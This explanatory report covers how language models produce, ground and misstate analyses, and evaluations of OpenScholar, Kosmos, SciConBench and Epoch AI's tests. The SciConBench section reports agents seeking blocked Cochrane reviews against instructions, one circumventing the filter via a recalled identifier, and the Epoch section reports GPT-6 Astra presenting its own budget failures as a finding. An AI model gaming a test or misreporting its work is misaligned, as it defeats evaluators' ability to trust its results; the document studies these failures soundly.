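# How well large language models synthesise current knowledge and analyse their users, and why they state errors with confidence

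## How a language model writes an analysis, and the kinds of error it can make

A large language model is a program that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and then train further to answer requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are assistants that run on such models. People ask them for facts and for synthesis, which means combining findings from several sources into a conclusion that no single source states. An assistant can tailor that conclusion to the person asking, using what they typed, files they uploaded or notes from earlier conversations. The resulting analysis can be current and mostly right but still include a study that nobody published or a price that expired two years ago. The wrong sentences read like the right ones, largely because of how the model produces text.

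### Predicting text

A model writes in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It computes a probability for every possible next token, given the request and the text so far. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___" as an example. "Right", "around" and "back" would all fit, and the choice among them is partly random, so the same question can get different answers.

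The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

p(answer | request) = p(token 1 | request) × p(token 2 | request, token 1) × …

Each factor measures how well a token fits the text before it. No step in the calculation checks whether the sentence is true, but sentences with high values are often true on common subjects, because the training text on those subjects is mostly right.

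The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the program over a huge body of text and have it guess each next token. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine its predictions. According to OpenAI, the model keeps only the adjusted weights and no copies of the text. (OpenAI also removes duplicate training text to reduce the risk of the model repeating it, so some near-verbatim output must be possible.) Recall from training therefore differs from looking something up. A great many documents name the capital of France, so the weights make "Paris" by far the most likely answer. The year a village library opened may appear in one document or none, but the model can still produce a year because a year fits the sentence. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text also has no labels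 marking statements as true or false.

After pretraining alone, a model does little more than continue text, and may well follow a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers. Anthropic (2026) describes this stage as "substantial" for its model Claude Sonnet 5.5. Post-training also affects how sure the answers sound. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out the character it wants the model to have, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it has. Other pressures in training work against this aim, chiefly scoring that favours a guess over an admission of ignorance.

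A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its pretraining text contains little or nothing. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff as April 30, 2026, so without a search the model has no information about the summer of 2026. Coverage of the last months before a cutoff is always thin, because people keep writing about any given month for years afterwards. Anthropic's *Models overview* separates the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable from the later date at which its training data ends. For one model, those dates are August 2025 and January 2026.

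### Putting new material in front of the model

Retrieval is the usual way around the cutoff. When a user asks a question, the software fetches documents and adds their text to the model's input, and the model uses that text as context when it predicts its answer. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* explains that ChatGPT's search tools are on by default, and that without them its responses rely on training alone. Even with retrieval, the model still uses what it learned in training, so a sentence in the answer may follow a fetched page closely, come from recall, or mix the two. The model generates all of these in the same way.

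A deep research agent extends retrieval into a long task. It plans a search, reads many pages over several steps and writes a cited report. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reduces the procedure to a cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user states the outcome they want, can edit a proposed plan before the work starts, and can interrupt the work midway to change the focus or the sources.

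Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, set the loop out formally. The agent has three possible actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a ranked list in which each item has a title, an address and a snippet of a line or two. A fetch returns the full content of one page. After each action the agent chooses the next one in the light of everything it has seen so far. The pages accumulate in an evidence pool D, and when the agent stops searching, it writes the report r from the question q and the pool:

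r = f<sub>θ</sub>(q, D)

The small θ stands for the model's weights, so the report depends on them as well as on the evidence. Suppose a user asks for a table of childcare costs in ten countries and the agent finds figures for only nine. The model can still produce a tenth figure from its weights. Yu and colleagues call this synthesis hallucination and associate it with requests that impose a complex structure on the report. They also note that an agent may rely on snippets without opening the page, or accept the first source it read when a second contradicts it. In their account, a good report has to be grounded in the evidence, consistent across sources and complete. When evidence is missing, trying to make the report complete can make it less grounded or less consistent.

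Memory adds material about the user, in the form of notes or past conversations that an assistant stores and reuses in later answers. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes how this has changed in ChatGPT. From April 2024, the assistant saved notes during a conversation, mostly on an explicit cue such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Since April 2025, a background process has also gone through past chats and written a description of the user from them. This captures details the user mentioned in passing, so the assistant can answer a question about "my photography setup" based on the camera the person owns. Notes can become outdated, however. In one of OpenAI's examples, an assistant recommends late-night food in Singapore to someone who flew home long ago. Notes written by a model may also contain inferences. A stored line that someone prefers quiet restaurants could be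 their own statement or a guess from two bookings.

### Kinds of error

OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". For research reports, it is more useful to define them slightly more widely, as false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. A figure without a source may be correct, but the reader has no grounds for believing it.

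Researchers disagree about where to draw the boundary between kinds of error, mainly because they disagree about what to compare a statement with. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the model's input and with its training text. In one example, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris, which is true of the world but wrong about the document. In another, the user asks about Storyhouse, a nonexistent Hong Kong bookshop, and the model describes its unique collection of novels. The model has no source to misread in this case, so the error is about the world. The difference matters to anyone checking a cited report, because a true sentence can still misreport the page it cites.

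Outdated facts do not fit either one neatly. A model whose training text ends in September 2023, asked for the most recent Summer Olympics, answers Tokyo. That was right when the training text was written but became wrong in the summer of 2024. Bang and colleagues do not call this a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training text. The user cannot inspect that text and just gets a wrong answer, but the distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A current web page can correct the Olympic answer, whereas no page can supply the bookshop's real stock, so the model should say that it found no such shop.

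A model can draw a faulty inference even when every fact it cites is right. For example, an agent might find that a city installed several hundred car chargers in one year and that electric car sales there rose the same year, then write that the chargers caused the rise. Both citations would be accurate and the conclusion might be true, but the sources do not establish it. This error is called over-inference when the conclusion is about the user's character, tastes or circumstances.

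A language model can make these errors without intending to mislead. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from what the model believes, with the intent that someone accept it as true. Whether language models believe anything is disputed, so the benchmark asks the model about a fact several times in neutral terms and counts a consistent answer as its belief. If the model then states the opposite under pressure, such as an instruction to protect a client's reputation, that counts as a lie. A model that gives a different birth date for the same obscure person each time has no consistent belief to contradict, so its wrong date is an error rather than a lie. Anthropic also tests separately for made-up facts and for statements that go against what the model believes. The two can look identical to a reader, because a single false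 sentence does not show what the model would have answered in neutral conditions.

### Confidence, and declining to answer

Calibration is how closely a model's stated or implied confidence matches how often it is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the standard definition, under which a fraction p of the predictions a model makes with confidence p are correct. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated but still wrong on three questions in ten, so calibration is separate from accuracy.

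Suppose three assistants each answer 100 questions, and each gets 90 right.

- Assistant A states 90% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence does not help anyone find the ten errors.
- Assistant B states 95% confidence on 80 questions and gets 76 of them right. It states 70% on the other 20 and gets 14 right. It is perfectly calibrated too, and six of its ten errors sit among the 20 answers it marked as doubtful.
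- Assistant C states 99% confidence every time. It is overconfident by nine percentage points.

Expected calibration error, a common measure, is calculated by grouping answers by stated confidence, finding the gap between confidence and the share correct in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size. A and B score 0 and C scores 0.09. B is plainly the most useful of the three, because its confidence is calibrated and also varies with the difficulty of the question.

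Abstention means saying "I don't know" instead of answering. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a range, from outright refusal to partial forms in which the model says it doesn't know but still offers a guess. If B declines its 20 doubtful questions, it ends with 76 right answers, four wrong ones and 20 blanks. Its errors fall from ten to four, but it also loses 14 correct answers, so a test that counts only correct answers would lower its score from 90 to 76.

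Models rarely state their confidence as a percentage in ordinary answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list two other signs of confidence: the token probabilities, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. These signs can disagree, and users normally see only the text. For example, a model writing the month in which a minor official was born might give each of the twelve months a probability of about one in twelve. If the software picks March, the model writes "She was born in March", which shows none of that uncertainty.

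### An illustration

The following briefing is an illustration, and everything in it is invented, including the supplier, the relief scheme and the survey. A woman who runs a bakery has told an assistant that her electricity contract ends on 31 March and that she uses 3,000 kilowatt-hours a month. She asks whether to take a three-year fixed price. The assistant opens one supplier's price page and writes:

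> Your current contract ends on 31 March. Northmoor Energy's small-business offer is open until 15 January, with a three-year fixed rate of 24 pence per kilowatt-hour. At 3,000 kilowatt-hours a month, you would pay £720 before standing charges. A fixed rate protects you if market prices rise but leaves you paying more if they fall. The regional relief scheme for food producers takes 10% off the bill. In a 2025 survey by the Small Bakeries Forum, 62% of members on fixed contracts paid less than they would have on variable ones. Since you value predictable costs over a possible saving, the three-year contract is the better choice.

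| Claim | Basis | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Her contract ends on 31 March | The user's words | Correct |
| The offer is open until 15 January | Retrieved source | Correct |
| The three-year rate is 24 pence | Retrieved source, misread | Wrong: 24 pence is the two-year rate, and three years costs 26 |
| She would pay £720 a month | Inference from her usage and the misread rate | Sound arithmetic, wrong result: £780 |
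| A fixed rate protects against price rises and costs more if prices fall | Recall | Correct |
| The relief scheme takes 10% off | Recall | Outdated: the scheme closed after the model's knowledge cutoff |
| 62% of surveyed members paid less | Nothing | No such survey exists |
| She values predictable costs over a saving | Inference from her question | Over-inference: she asked about a fixed price and stated no preference |
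| The three-year contract is the better choice | Inference from the claims above | Unsupported |

All nine claims are flat statements, so the grammar doesn't distinguish the date she typed herself from the survey that never took place. Precision doesn't help either, because the invented 62% is as exact as the closing date on the supplier's page. The word "since" presents a guess about her as a reason she had given. She can correct that guess and confirm her own contract date without help. To check the rate, she would have to open the page and find the row for three-year contracts. A link beside the figure would open the page, but she would still have to find the row.

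The assistant could have written "you told me", "Northmoor's page lists" or "I am assuming". Those phrases would help if they were accurate. But the model predicts their tokens the same way it predicts the rest, so it can write "according to Northmoor" in front of a number that came from its weights.

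## OpenScholar and Kosmos: reviewing scientific literature and drawing conclusions from it

A literature review gathers the studies on a question, reports what each one found and works out what they show together. Two systems built for this work, OpenScholar and Kosmos, have been tested in unusual detail. OpenScholar answers research questions from a store of 45 million papers. Kosmos reads about 1,500 papers in a single run while also analysing a dataset. Kosmos was much better at reporting individual findings than at interpreting them, and SciConBench, a Princeton benchmark, found a similar weakness in newer models.

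### How OpenScholar builds an answer

The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, developed OpenScholar and published it in *Nature* in February 2026. Asai, He and colleagues had described the procedure in a preprint, *OpenScholar* (2024).

OpenScholar draws on a store of 45 million open-access papers. The team cut the text of each paper into blocks of 250 words and attached the paper's title to every block, which gave 234 million passages. A small model then converted each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places passages on similar subjects close together. When a user asks a question, the same model converts it into a vector too, and the software fetches the 100 nearest passages. A keyword search of Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, adds abstracts, and a web search limited to academic sites adds ten more results.

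Many of these passages are on the right subject but don't help answer the question, because the first model processes the question and each passage separately. A second model, the reranker, processes them together, scores each passage for relevance and ranks them. The software keeps at most three passages from any one paper and gives some weight to the paper's citation count. In the tests, the writing model received the top ten passages for questions that needed several papers, so its first draft about a whole research area was based on roughly 2,500 words of source text.

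The writing model drafts an answer with citations to particular passages. It then writes up to three comments on the draft, for example that the answer covers results from only one type of task. If a comment identifies missing material, the model also writes a search query, which the software uses to fetch more passages. The model revises the draft once for each comment. Finally, it checks that the retrieved passages support every claim that needs a source, and adds any missing citations.

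The same model drafts, criticises, revises and checks, so it can easily miss the same mistake at every step. Revision can also make a draft worse. While preparing training data, Asai and colleagues had a model compare first drafts with final versions, and it chose the first draft about 20% of the time because the final version was over-edited or repetitive.

The OpenScholar team tested the pipeline with several writing models. One version, OpenScholar-8B, uses a small open model that the team trained on the pipeline's output. Another uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024.

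### Comparing OpenScholar with experts

The team built a benchmark, ScholarQABench, to measure all this. Its core is 2,967 questions that researchers wrote about computer science, physics, biomedicine and neuroscience, each of which needs several papers to answer. (The University of Washington gives rounded totals of 3,000 questions and 250 long answers for the published version.) For 2,759 of the questions, there is no reference answer, so the benchmark scores only the citations. For 100 computer science questions, annotators with doctorates listed the points a good answer must or should contain, 4.4 per question on average. Those points make up 60% of the correctness score, and general qualities such as length and expertise make up the rest. A language model marks the answers. For the remaining 108 questions, doctoral students and working scientists wrote full answers without using a language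 model, taking an average of 56 minutes each.

On the computer science questions, GPT-4o scored 45.0 out of 100 for correctness without retrieved passages, 52.4 with them, and 57.7 with the full OpenScholar pipeline. The passages alone therefore accounted for more than half of the gain. OpenScholar-8B, a far smaller model, scored 51.1, which was 6.1 points above GPT-4o alone and 5.5 above PaperQA2, a rival literature agent. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026) reports the same margins for the published paper.

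Citations showed a larger difference. When the team asked GPT-4o for recent literature without giving it a search tool, it fabricated between 78% and 90% of its references, depending on the field. The evaluators checked this by looking up each title. OpenScholar cites passages it has retrieved, and Nature Asia describes its citation accuracy as similar to that of human experts. That accuracy is lower than the comparison suggests. On the computer science questions, OpenScholar-8B scored 47.9 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many claims have a supporting citation with how many citations support their claim.

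The 78–90% range is out of date because it describes a 2024 model reciting titles from memory, whereas current research agents search before they write. But Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) still describes general-purpose systems as often citing irrelevant work or making up sources, and commercial research agents still produce some links that never existed. Agents with search tools can also invent what a source found. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents gave precise effect sizes that appeared in none of the sources they had retrieved. A reader who checks only that the references exist would miss such an error.

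In OpenScholar's best-known result, sixteen scientists compared expert-written and AI-generated answers to the same questions. They preferred OpenScholar-8B's answer to the expert's 51% of the time, which is a tie. They preferred GPT-4o's answer 32% of the time when it worked alone and 70% of the time when it used the OpenScholar pipeline, so the pipeline more than doubled how often it beat the experts.

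Length accounts for part of OpenScholar's advantage. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*, its two versions wrote 1,447 and 706 words on average against the experts' 424, and the OpenScholar paper attributes their advantage mainly to greater breadth and depth. Someone with only an hour will leave topics out, and a reader comparing two answers notices a missing topic at once, but a misreported result is much harder to spot without opening the paper it came from. The comparison is good evidence that scientists found the long answers useful, but weak evidence of how many of their sentences were right. OpenScholar's developers say that such systems cannot fully automate the work of reviewing literature.

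### Kosmos: reading papers and analysing data together

While OpenScholar reports other people's conclusions, Kosmos is meant to reach its own. The San Francisco company Edison Scientific introduced it in November 2025. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a broad objective, and it works for up to 12 hours before writing its reports.

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run as a series of cycles. In each cycle, the system starts up to ten tasks in parallel. Some agents write and run code on the data, while others search for and read papers. Summaries of their results go into what the developers call a world model, a structured record of everything the run has found. The system uses this record to choose the tasks for the next cycle, so a pattern in the data can lead to a literature search, or a paper to a new analysis. The record also lets hundreds of separate agents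 share their findings. Earlier systems tended to lose coherence after far fewer steps.

An average run includes 166 data analysis tasks with 42,000 lines of code, plus 36 literature tasks that cover the 1,500 papers. At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports in which every statement cites either a paper or the notebook containing the analysis. The developers estimate that a run equals 4.1 months of expert work, assuming a person needs 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis. Academic collaborators estimate about six months. Both estimates measure the amount of work, not how much of it was correct.

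In one run on heart disease, Kosmos and a team of human analysts used the same genetic data to look for proteins that influence scarring of the heart muscle. Each found 32 proteins, 31 of them in common, and both ranked the protein SOD2 first. To explain how SOD2 might be regulated, Kosmos then proposed that a genetic variant disrupts a site where a particular small RNA molecule attaches. The researchers checked the databases that predict such sites and found none at that position, so the proposed mechanism had little support.

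### What the 102 statements showed

To find out how common this was, the developers took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted. The scientists could not see the code or the papers that Kosmos had cited. They checked statements about the data by writing their own analysis and comparing results, and statements about the literature by looking for support in published papers.

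A different rule applied to synthesis statements, which Kosmos reached by combining results. The evaluators received a summary of the relevant findings, had to assume it was correct, and judged only whether the conclusion was a reasonable inference from it.

| Basis of the statement | Statements | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
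| Synthesis | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

Mitchener and colleagues publish the total and the percentages, and the counts in the table follow from them. The 57.9% describes only the inferential step, because under the special rule a conclusion that followed properly from a wrong number would still have counted as accurate. In a real report, errors in the underlying facts would add to the errors in inference.

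The experiment behind one of the three reports illustrates a synthesis error. Researchers activated neurons that lower body temperature in two groups of mice. One group cooled down, the other stayed in a warm enclosure, and a third group served as controls. Only the cooled mice had some protection against brain injury, and Kosmos had to look for chemical changes that might explain it.

Cell membranes stiffen in the cold, and polyunsaturated fats help to keep them fluid. Kosmos measured the share of these fats in one common type of membrane lipid. It was 31.0% in the cooled mice, 30.0% in the warm ones and 30.6% in the controls, which did not differ significantly from either group. Kosmos concluded that the cooled mice were remodelling their membranes to adapt to the cold, which could help to preserve membrane function. The evaluator agreed that such fats keep membranes fluid but rejected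 the conclusion. A difference of one percentage point might be too small to matter, other membrane components could offset it, and the controls fell between the two groups, which counted against the idea.

The same report contains an inference that the evaluator accepted. Two substances, betaine and carnosine, rose together in the cooled mice only. Kosmos attributed this to temperature and ruled out the activated neurons as the cause. The experiment's design supports that conclusion, because the warm mice had the same neurons activated and did not show the change. By contrast, nothing in the data connects a slightly different mix of fats with protection from the cold.

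Mistakes of fact are easier to catch. In one refuted data statement, an agent had apparently mixed up values from different mice, which made a weak correlation look strong, and the evaluator found the error by redoing the analysis. The same check would find nothing wrong with the membrane claim, because its figures are all correct. Kosmos puts a citation beside every statement, which is one of its main selling points, but this doesn't help much here because the reader has to know enough biology to see that the conclusion is too strong. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge the tendency and suggest that Kosmos confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

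The 57.9% is a rough estimate because it comes from only 19 statements. A standard 95% confidence interval around 11 out of 19 runs from about 36% to 77%. The statements also come from just three reports, and those from the same report share a dataset and a line of argument. Of the factual statements, 70 out of 83 were right. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but its exact size is uncertain.

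Edison Scientific, which developed Kosmos, also had a large part in evaluating it. The company chose the reports, extracted the statements and wrote the instructions. When an evaluator answered "unsure" because a statement was unclear, the company clarified it and asked for a definite verdict. But the company had little reason to make Kosmos look worse at synthesis than it is, and it published examples of the refuted statements with the evaluators' reasons.

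### An outside audit in radiation biology

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested Kosmos without its developer's involvement. They rebuilt the analysis behind three hypotheses that Kosmos had generated from public datasets on radiation and cancer. One of these hypotheses named two genes.

The auditors compared the genes Kosmos had picked with genes picked at random. Suppose Kosmos picks five genes as predictors of how cells respond to radiation. The auditors calculate how well those five predict the response, then repeat the calculation for 10,000 random sets of five. If most random sets predict it as well, the original five are not special, however good the biological explanation is.

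| What Kosmos proposed | Result on the same data | Random genes that did at least as well | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of DNA damage response genes before radiation predicts how strongly cells switch on the genes that p53, a tumour-suppressing protein, controls | Correlation of −0.40 across 4 cell lines | 75.6% | Not supported |
| Activity of the gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation suppresses one group of genes | Correlation of 0.23 across 16 breast cancer cell lines | 34.1% | Not supported |
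| Activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group of genes | Correlation of 0.70 across the same 16 lines | 0.39% | Supported |
| A 12-gene score predicts when prostate cancer returns after radiotherapy and hormone treatment | Ranks 248 patients modestly better than chance (0.613, where 0.5 is chance); hazard ratio of 2.46 | 1.7% for the ranking, 37.4% for the hazard ratio | Uncertain |

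CDO1 is a success, because specialists do not usually associate the gene with radiation and fewer than one in 200 random genes matched it. The prostate score contains some information about which patients relapse sooner, but more than a third of random 12-gene scores separated patients by at least as much, perhaps because many genes reflect how fast a tumour's cells divide. Nusrat and Nusrat see the main danger here as a system presenting a familiar signal as a discovery.

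They call the p53 hypothesis refuted, which goes a little too far. With only four cell lines, even a perfect match between the two rankings would have a two-sided p-value of 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the data could neither establish the hypothesis nor rule it out. The data do show that Kosmos presented an interesting-sounding finding on almost no evidence. The finding is easy to believe because a cell has to detect damage before p53 can respond to it.

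The audit is small and reused Kosmos's datasets, so even CDO1 still needs a test on fresh data. Random genes are also an imperfect comparison, because genes in the same pathway tend to rise and fall together. Still, one clear success and one result in doubt among four proposals is consistent with what the developers' own evaluators found when they assessed synthesis alone.

### SciConBench: blocking the published answer

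Whether an inference counts as "reasonable" depends a lot on the evaluator's judgment. SciConBench instead compares an agent's conclusions with ones experts have already written. It takes these from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, which doctors and health authorities rely on heavily. For each Cochrane review, specialists search for all the relevant studies on a medical question, grade the quality of the evidence, reconcile conflicting results and write a short conclusion. This can take more than two years.

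Jung and colleagues turned each Cochrane review's stated objective into a question and kept the experts' conclusion as the reference answer. By October 2026, SciConBench had 9,214 questions. It grows every month as Cochrane publishes new reviews, and its dashboard tracks new models from seven leading laboratories. New reviews matter because a model cannot have memorised a conclusion that appeared after its training data ended.

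An agent with web access could look the answer up, so the researchers put a filter between the agents and the web, a setup they call a clean room. The filter removes search results from Cochrane's own sites, results with the review's title and anything newer than the review, since later articles may repeat its conclusion. It also blocks any web page that contains the word "cochrane". The filter was necessary because agents searched for the reviews despite instructions not to use them. DeepSeek V4 Pro got around an early version by recalling a review's identifier from training and requesting the article directly from a medical database.

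### Atomic facts, precision, recall and F1

The scoring begins by splitting the agent's and the experts' conclusions into atomic facts, which are statements that each contain a single piece of information. For example, one Cochrane review concludes that surgery to remove a clot after a certain type of brain haemorrhage may improve patients' ability to function, may reduce deaths overall and may reduce deaths within 30 days. That conclusion contains three atomic facts, and an agent might get one right and leave out the other two.

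Precision measures how much of the agent's answer agrees with the review. If S is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports and C is the share that it contradicts, then

precision = S × (1 − C)

The second factor is an extra penalty for contradictions. Recall is the share of the experts' facts that the agent's answer covers. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

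Suppose an agent writes 20 facts. The review supports ten of them, contradicts two and does not address the other eight. Precision is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If the experts' conclusion contains ten facts and the agent covers four of them, recall is 0.40 and F1 is about 0.42. An agent cannot raise F1 very far by writing one safe sentence, which would have very low recall, or by writing everything it can think of, which would lower precision. In practice, longer conclusions had higher recall and lower precision, so length, which impressed OpenScholar's readers, is not automatically an advantage here.

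### The scores and what they mean

OpenAI's o3-deep-research came top in the first round of tests, with an F1 of 0.508 with the open web and 0.337 in the clean room. The latest results, from September 2026, cover 185 reviews published since July 2025. GPT-6.1 Sol leads with 0.411, and six other recent models score between 0.299 and 0.324. GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 is below both its precision (0.440) and its recall (0.450) because the benchmark calculates F1 for each review before averaging. Claude Opus 5.5 covered slightly more of the experts' facts, with a recall of 0.481, but its precision was only 0.264. The two rounds used different reviews, so the rise from 0.337 to 0.411 is a rough guide to progress.

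An answer with an F1 of 0.411 can still be mostly true, because precision counts a fact that the review doesn't support as a miss, even if it is true and comes from a good study. In the clean room, the review supported 45% of o3-deep-research's facts, contradicted 6% and did neither for the other 49%. But a typical conclusion from that agent contained about 30 facts, and 73% of its conclusions contradicted the experts at least once.

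It is also hard to say what a good human score would be. When Jung and colleagues submitted the experts' own conclusions as if an agent had written them, the conclusions scored 0.95, so the scoring method itself takes few points off a matching answer. But nobody has asked a second group of experts to answer the questions independently, and two careful teams would probably choose different facts. The labels are also noisy. A language model assigns them, and two doctors tested this approach by labelling a sample. The doctors agreed with each other 69% of the time on whether a review supports a given fact, and the model agreed with them about as often, so the averages are more reliable than any single label.

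The clearest evidence about synthesis comes from testing the same model without search, with open web search, and with search that filtered out the published answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, scored 0.291 from recall alone, 0.382 with open search, and 0.297 with filtered search. GPT-5.1 also did no better with filtered search than with no search. Access to the underlying studies barely helped these models, and most of the benefit of searching came from finding a conclusion that someone else had already written. A manual check of 150 filtered and unfiltered results found that the filter had removed few useful studies, and the filter blocked at most about 7% of the agents' attempts to open a web page.

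The researchers also read 20 agent logs to see where the agents failed. In 18 logs, the agent made mistakes in synthesising the evidence, while in only six did it make mistakes in finding or selecting sources. In some cases, an agent had retrieved the Cochrane review itself, which called the evidence very uncertain, and still wrote that the treatment worked.

A closer reading of 30 conclusions showed several recurring errors, usually conclusions that were stronger or broader than the evidence, much as with Kosmos and the membranes. Some answers got the direction of an effect wrong. On brain haemorrhage, o3-deep-research cited two large trials and some pooled analyses to conclude that early open surgery brought no significant improvement in survival or recovery, whereas the experts found that clot removal may improve both. Other answers misjudged the strength of the evidence. Gemini 3 Pro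 described high-quality evidence that the DASH diet, a low-salt eating plan, prevents heart disease, but Cochrane rates the certainty as low to very low and calls the effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive. Others were too general. For treatments of obesity in young children, Perplexity's sonar-reasoning-pro reported consistent improvements in weight, activity and diet, whereas the experts concluded that quality of life might improve slightly.

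Ai2's successor to OpenScholar, DR Tulu, extends the approach with searches over several steps. It came last in the first round of these tests, with a clean-room F1 of 0.145. This is partly because it is a small model and often failed to follow the required format, but the way it searched probably explains more of the result. About 93% of its tool calls fetched short snippets from papers, and it almost never opened a full page. A few well-chosen passages may be enough for an overview of a field, but an agent has to read how each trial was done to weigh conflicting results.

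Jung and colleagues also tested three services that patients and doctors already use, without any filter. OpenEvidence, a specialised assistant for clinicians, scored 0.522. Google's AI Overview, which appears above ordinary search results, scored 0.384, and its AI Mode scored 0.361. The Cochrane conclusion was freely available to all three, but about half of OpenEvidence's answers and more than half of Google's contradicted it on at least one point.

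## Epoch AI and Ethan Mollick test the newest models on real work

SciConBench compares each answer with a published conclusion, but most office work has no such conclusion to check against, so a manager reads the draft and decides whether it is good enough to use. In autumn 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI judged the leading models this way on its own work, and the business professor Ethan Mollick gave one of them several ambitious projects. Some of the most serious faults they found were misinterpretations in work whose details were accurate. In one experiment, a model counted its failed runs correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

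### Eleven tasks from Epoch's own work

Epoch AI studies trends in AI and runs its own benchmarks. Its *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how, in early 2026, researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI agents to do three tasks from his job. They failed all three. Claude Code rebuilt the website for an economic model, but many of the new version's predictions were far from the original's. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent, copied an article into the newsletter software and made up the footnotes. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article about a survey of AI forecasts. The article suggested that forecasters had underestimated progress in cybersecurity partly because the subject gets less public attention. Ho saw no justification for this claim. He gave Claude about forty comments over two rounds, but the article still had so many small errors that he preferred to start again.

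In October, Epoch published a larger test, the Epoch Automation Reports, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Six leading models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much background information as a new employee would, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch graded the work by hand against its own standards, according to *Kelly Hong*, an Epoch AI page about one of the researchers behind the test.

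The graders used rubrics listing what they would check in an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric items. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

By that standard, 65% is a fail, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. Some rubric items are also much harder than others, so the score doesn't mean that the models are about two-thirds of the way to doing the job. Suppose a rubric for a research plan has 20 items and a model meets 13 of them. If the other seven include an experiment that could answer the research question, most of the difficult work remains. Hong and colleagues similarly found that the models came up with promising research directions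 but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

A reviewer also has to find the faults before fixing them. A model that meets 13 of 20 items does not mark the seven it missed, so the reviewer has to check all 20.

The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgment. For one graphic, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart with too much information to communicate anything well, which can happen even when every number is right. Epoch's designer made a simple chart for the same task.

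Epoch removed one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models can do makes the remaining set harder, so the average score can understate how much of Epoch's work models now do.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others in November. None met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index, up from 166 for Fable 5.1 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The employee standard is pass or fail, so a model could have improved a lot since October and still have missed it.

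### An experiment with too small a token budget

One of the October tasks involved a pilot experiment, a small trial before a full study. GPT-6 Astra had to evaluate other models, and it set a token budget, the maximum number of tokens a model may generate in one run. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning counts toward the budget. If the budget runs out before the model answers, the run ends without an answer.

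GPT-6 Astra set the budget too low, which caused 22% of the runs to return no answer. But it then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Some invented numbers show how a correct count can lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose the pilot has 200 runs. In 44 of them, or 22%, the model returns nothing. Of the other 156 answers, 117 are right and 39 are wrong. The analyst has three ways to deal with the 44 blanks:

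| Treatment of the blank runs | Accuracy | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 117 / 200 = 58.5% | Performance within this budget |
| Leave them out | 117 / 156 = 75% | Performance on the runs that finished |
| Repeat them with enough tokens | Somewhere from 58.5% to 80.5% | Performance when the budget is not the obstacle |

The first two figures are correct calculations from the log, but neither measures what the models can do with enough room to answer. If c is the share of all runs with a right answer and m is the share with no answer, and a larger budget would not change the finished answers, then

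c ≤ accuracy with enough tokens ≤ c + m

With m at 0.22, the range is 22 percentage points wide. Leaving out the blanks gives a single number, but it is probably too high, because harder problems tend to need more reasoning, which makes the model more likely to run out of tokens.

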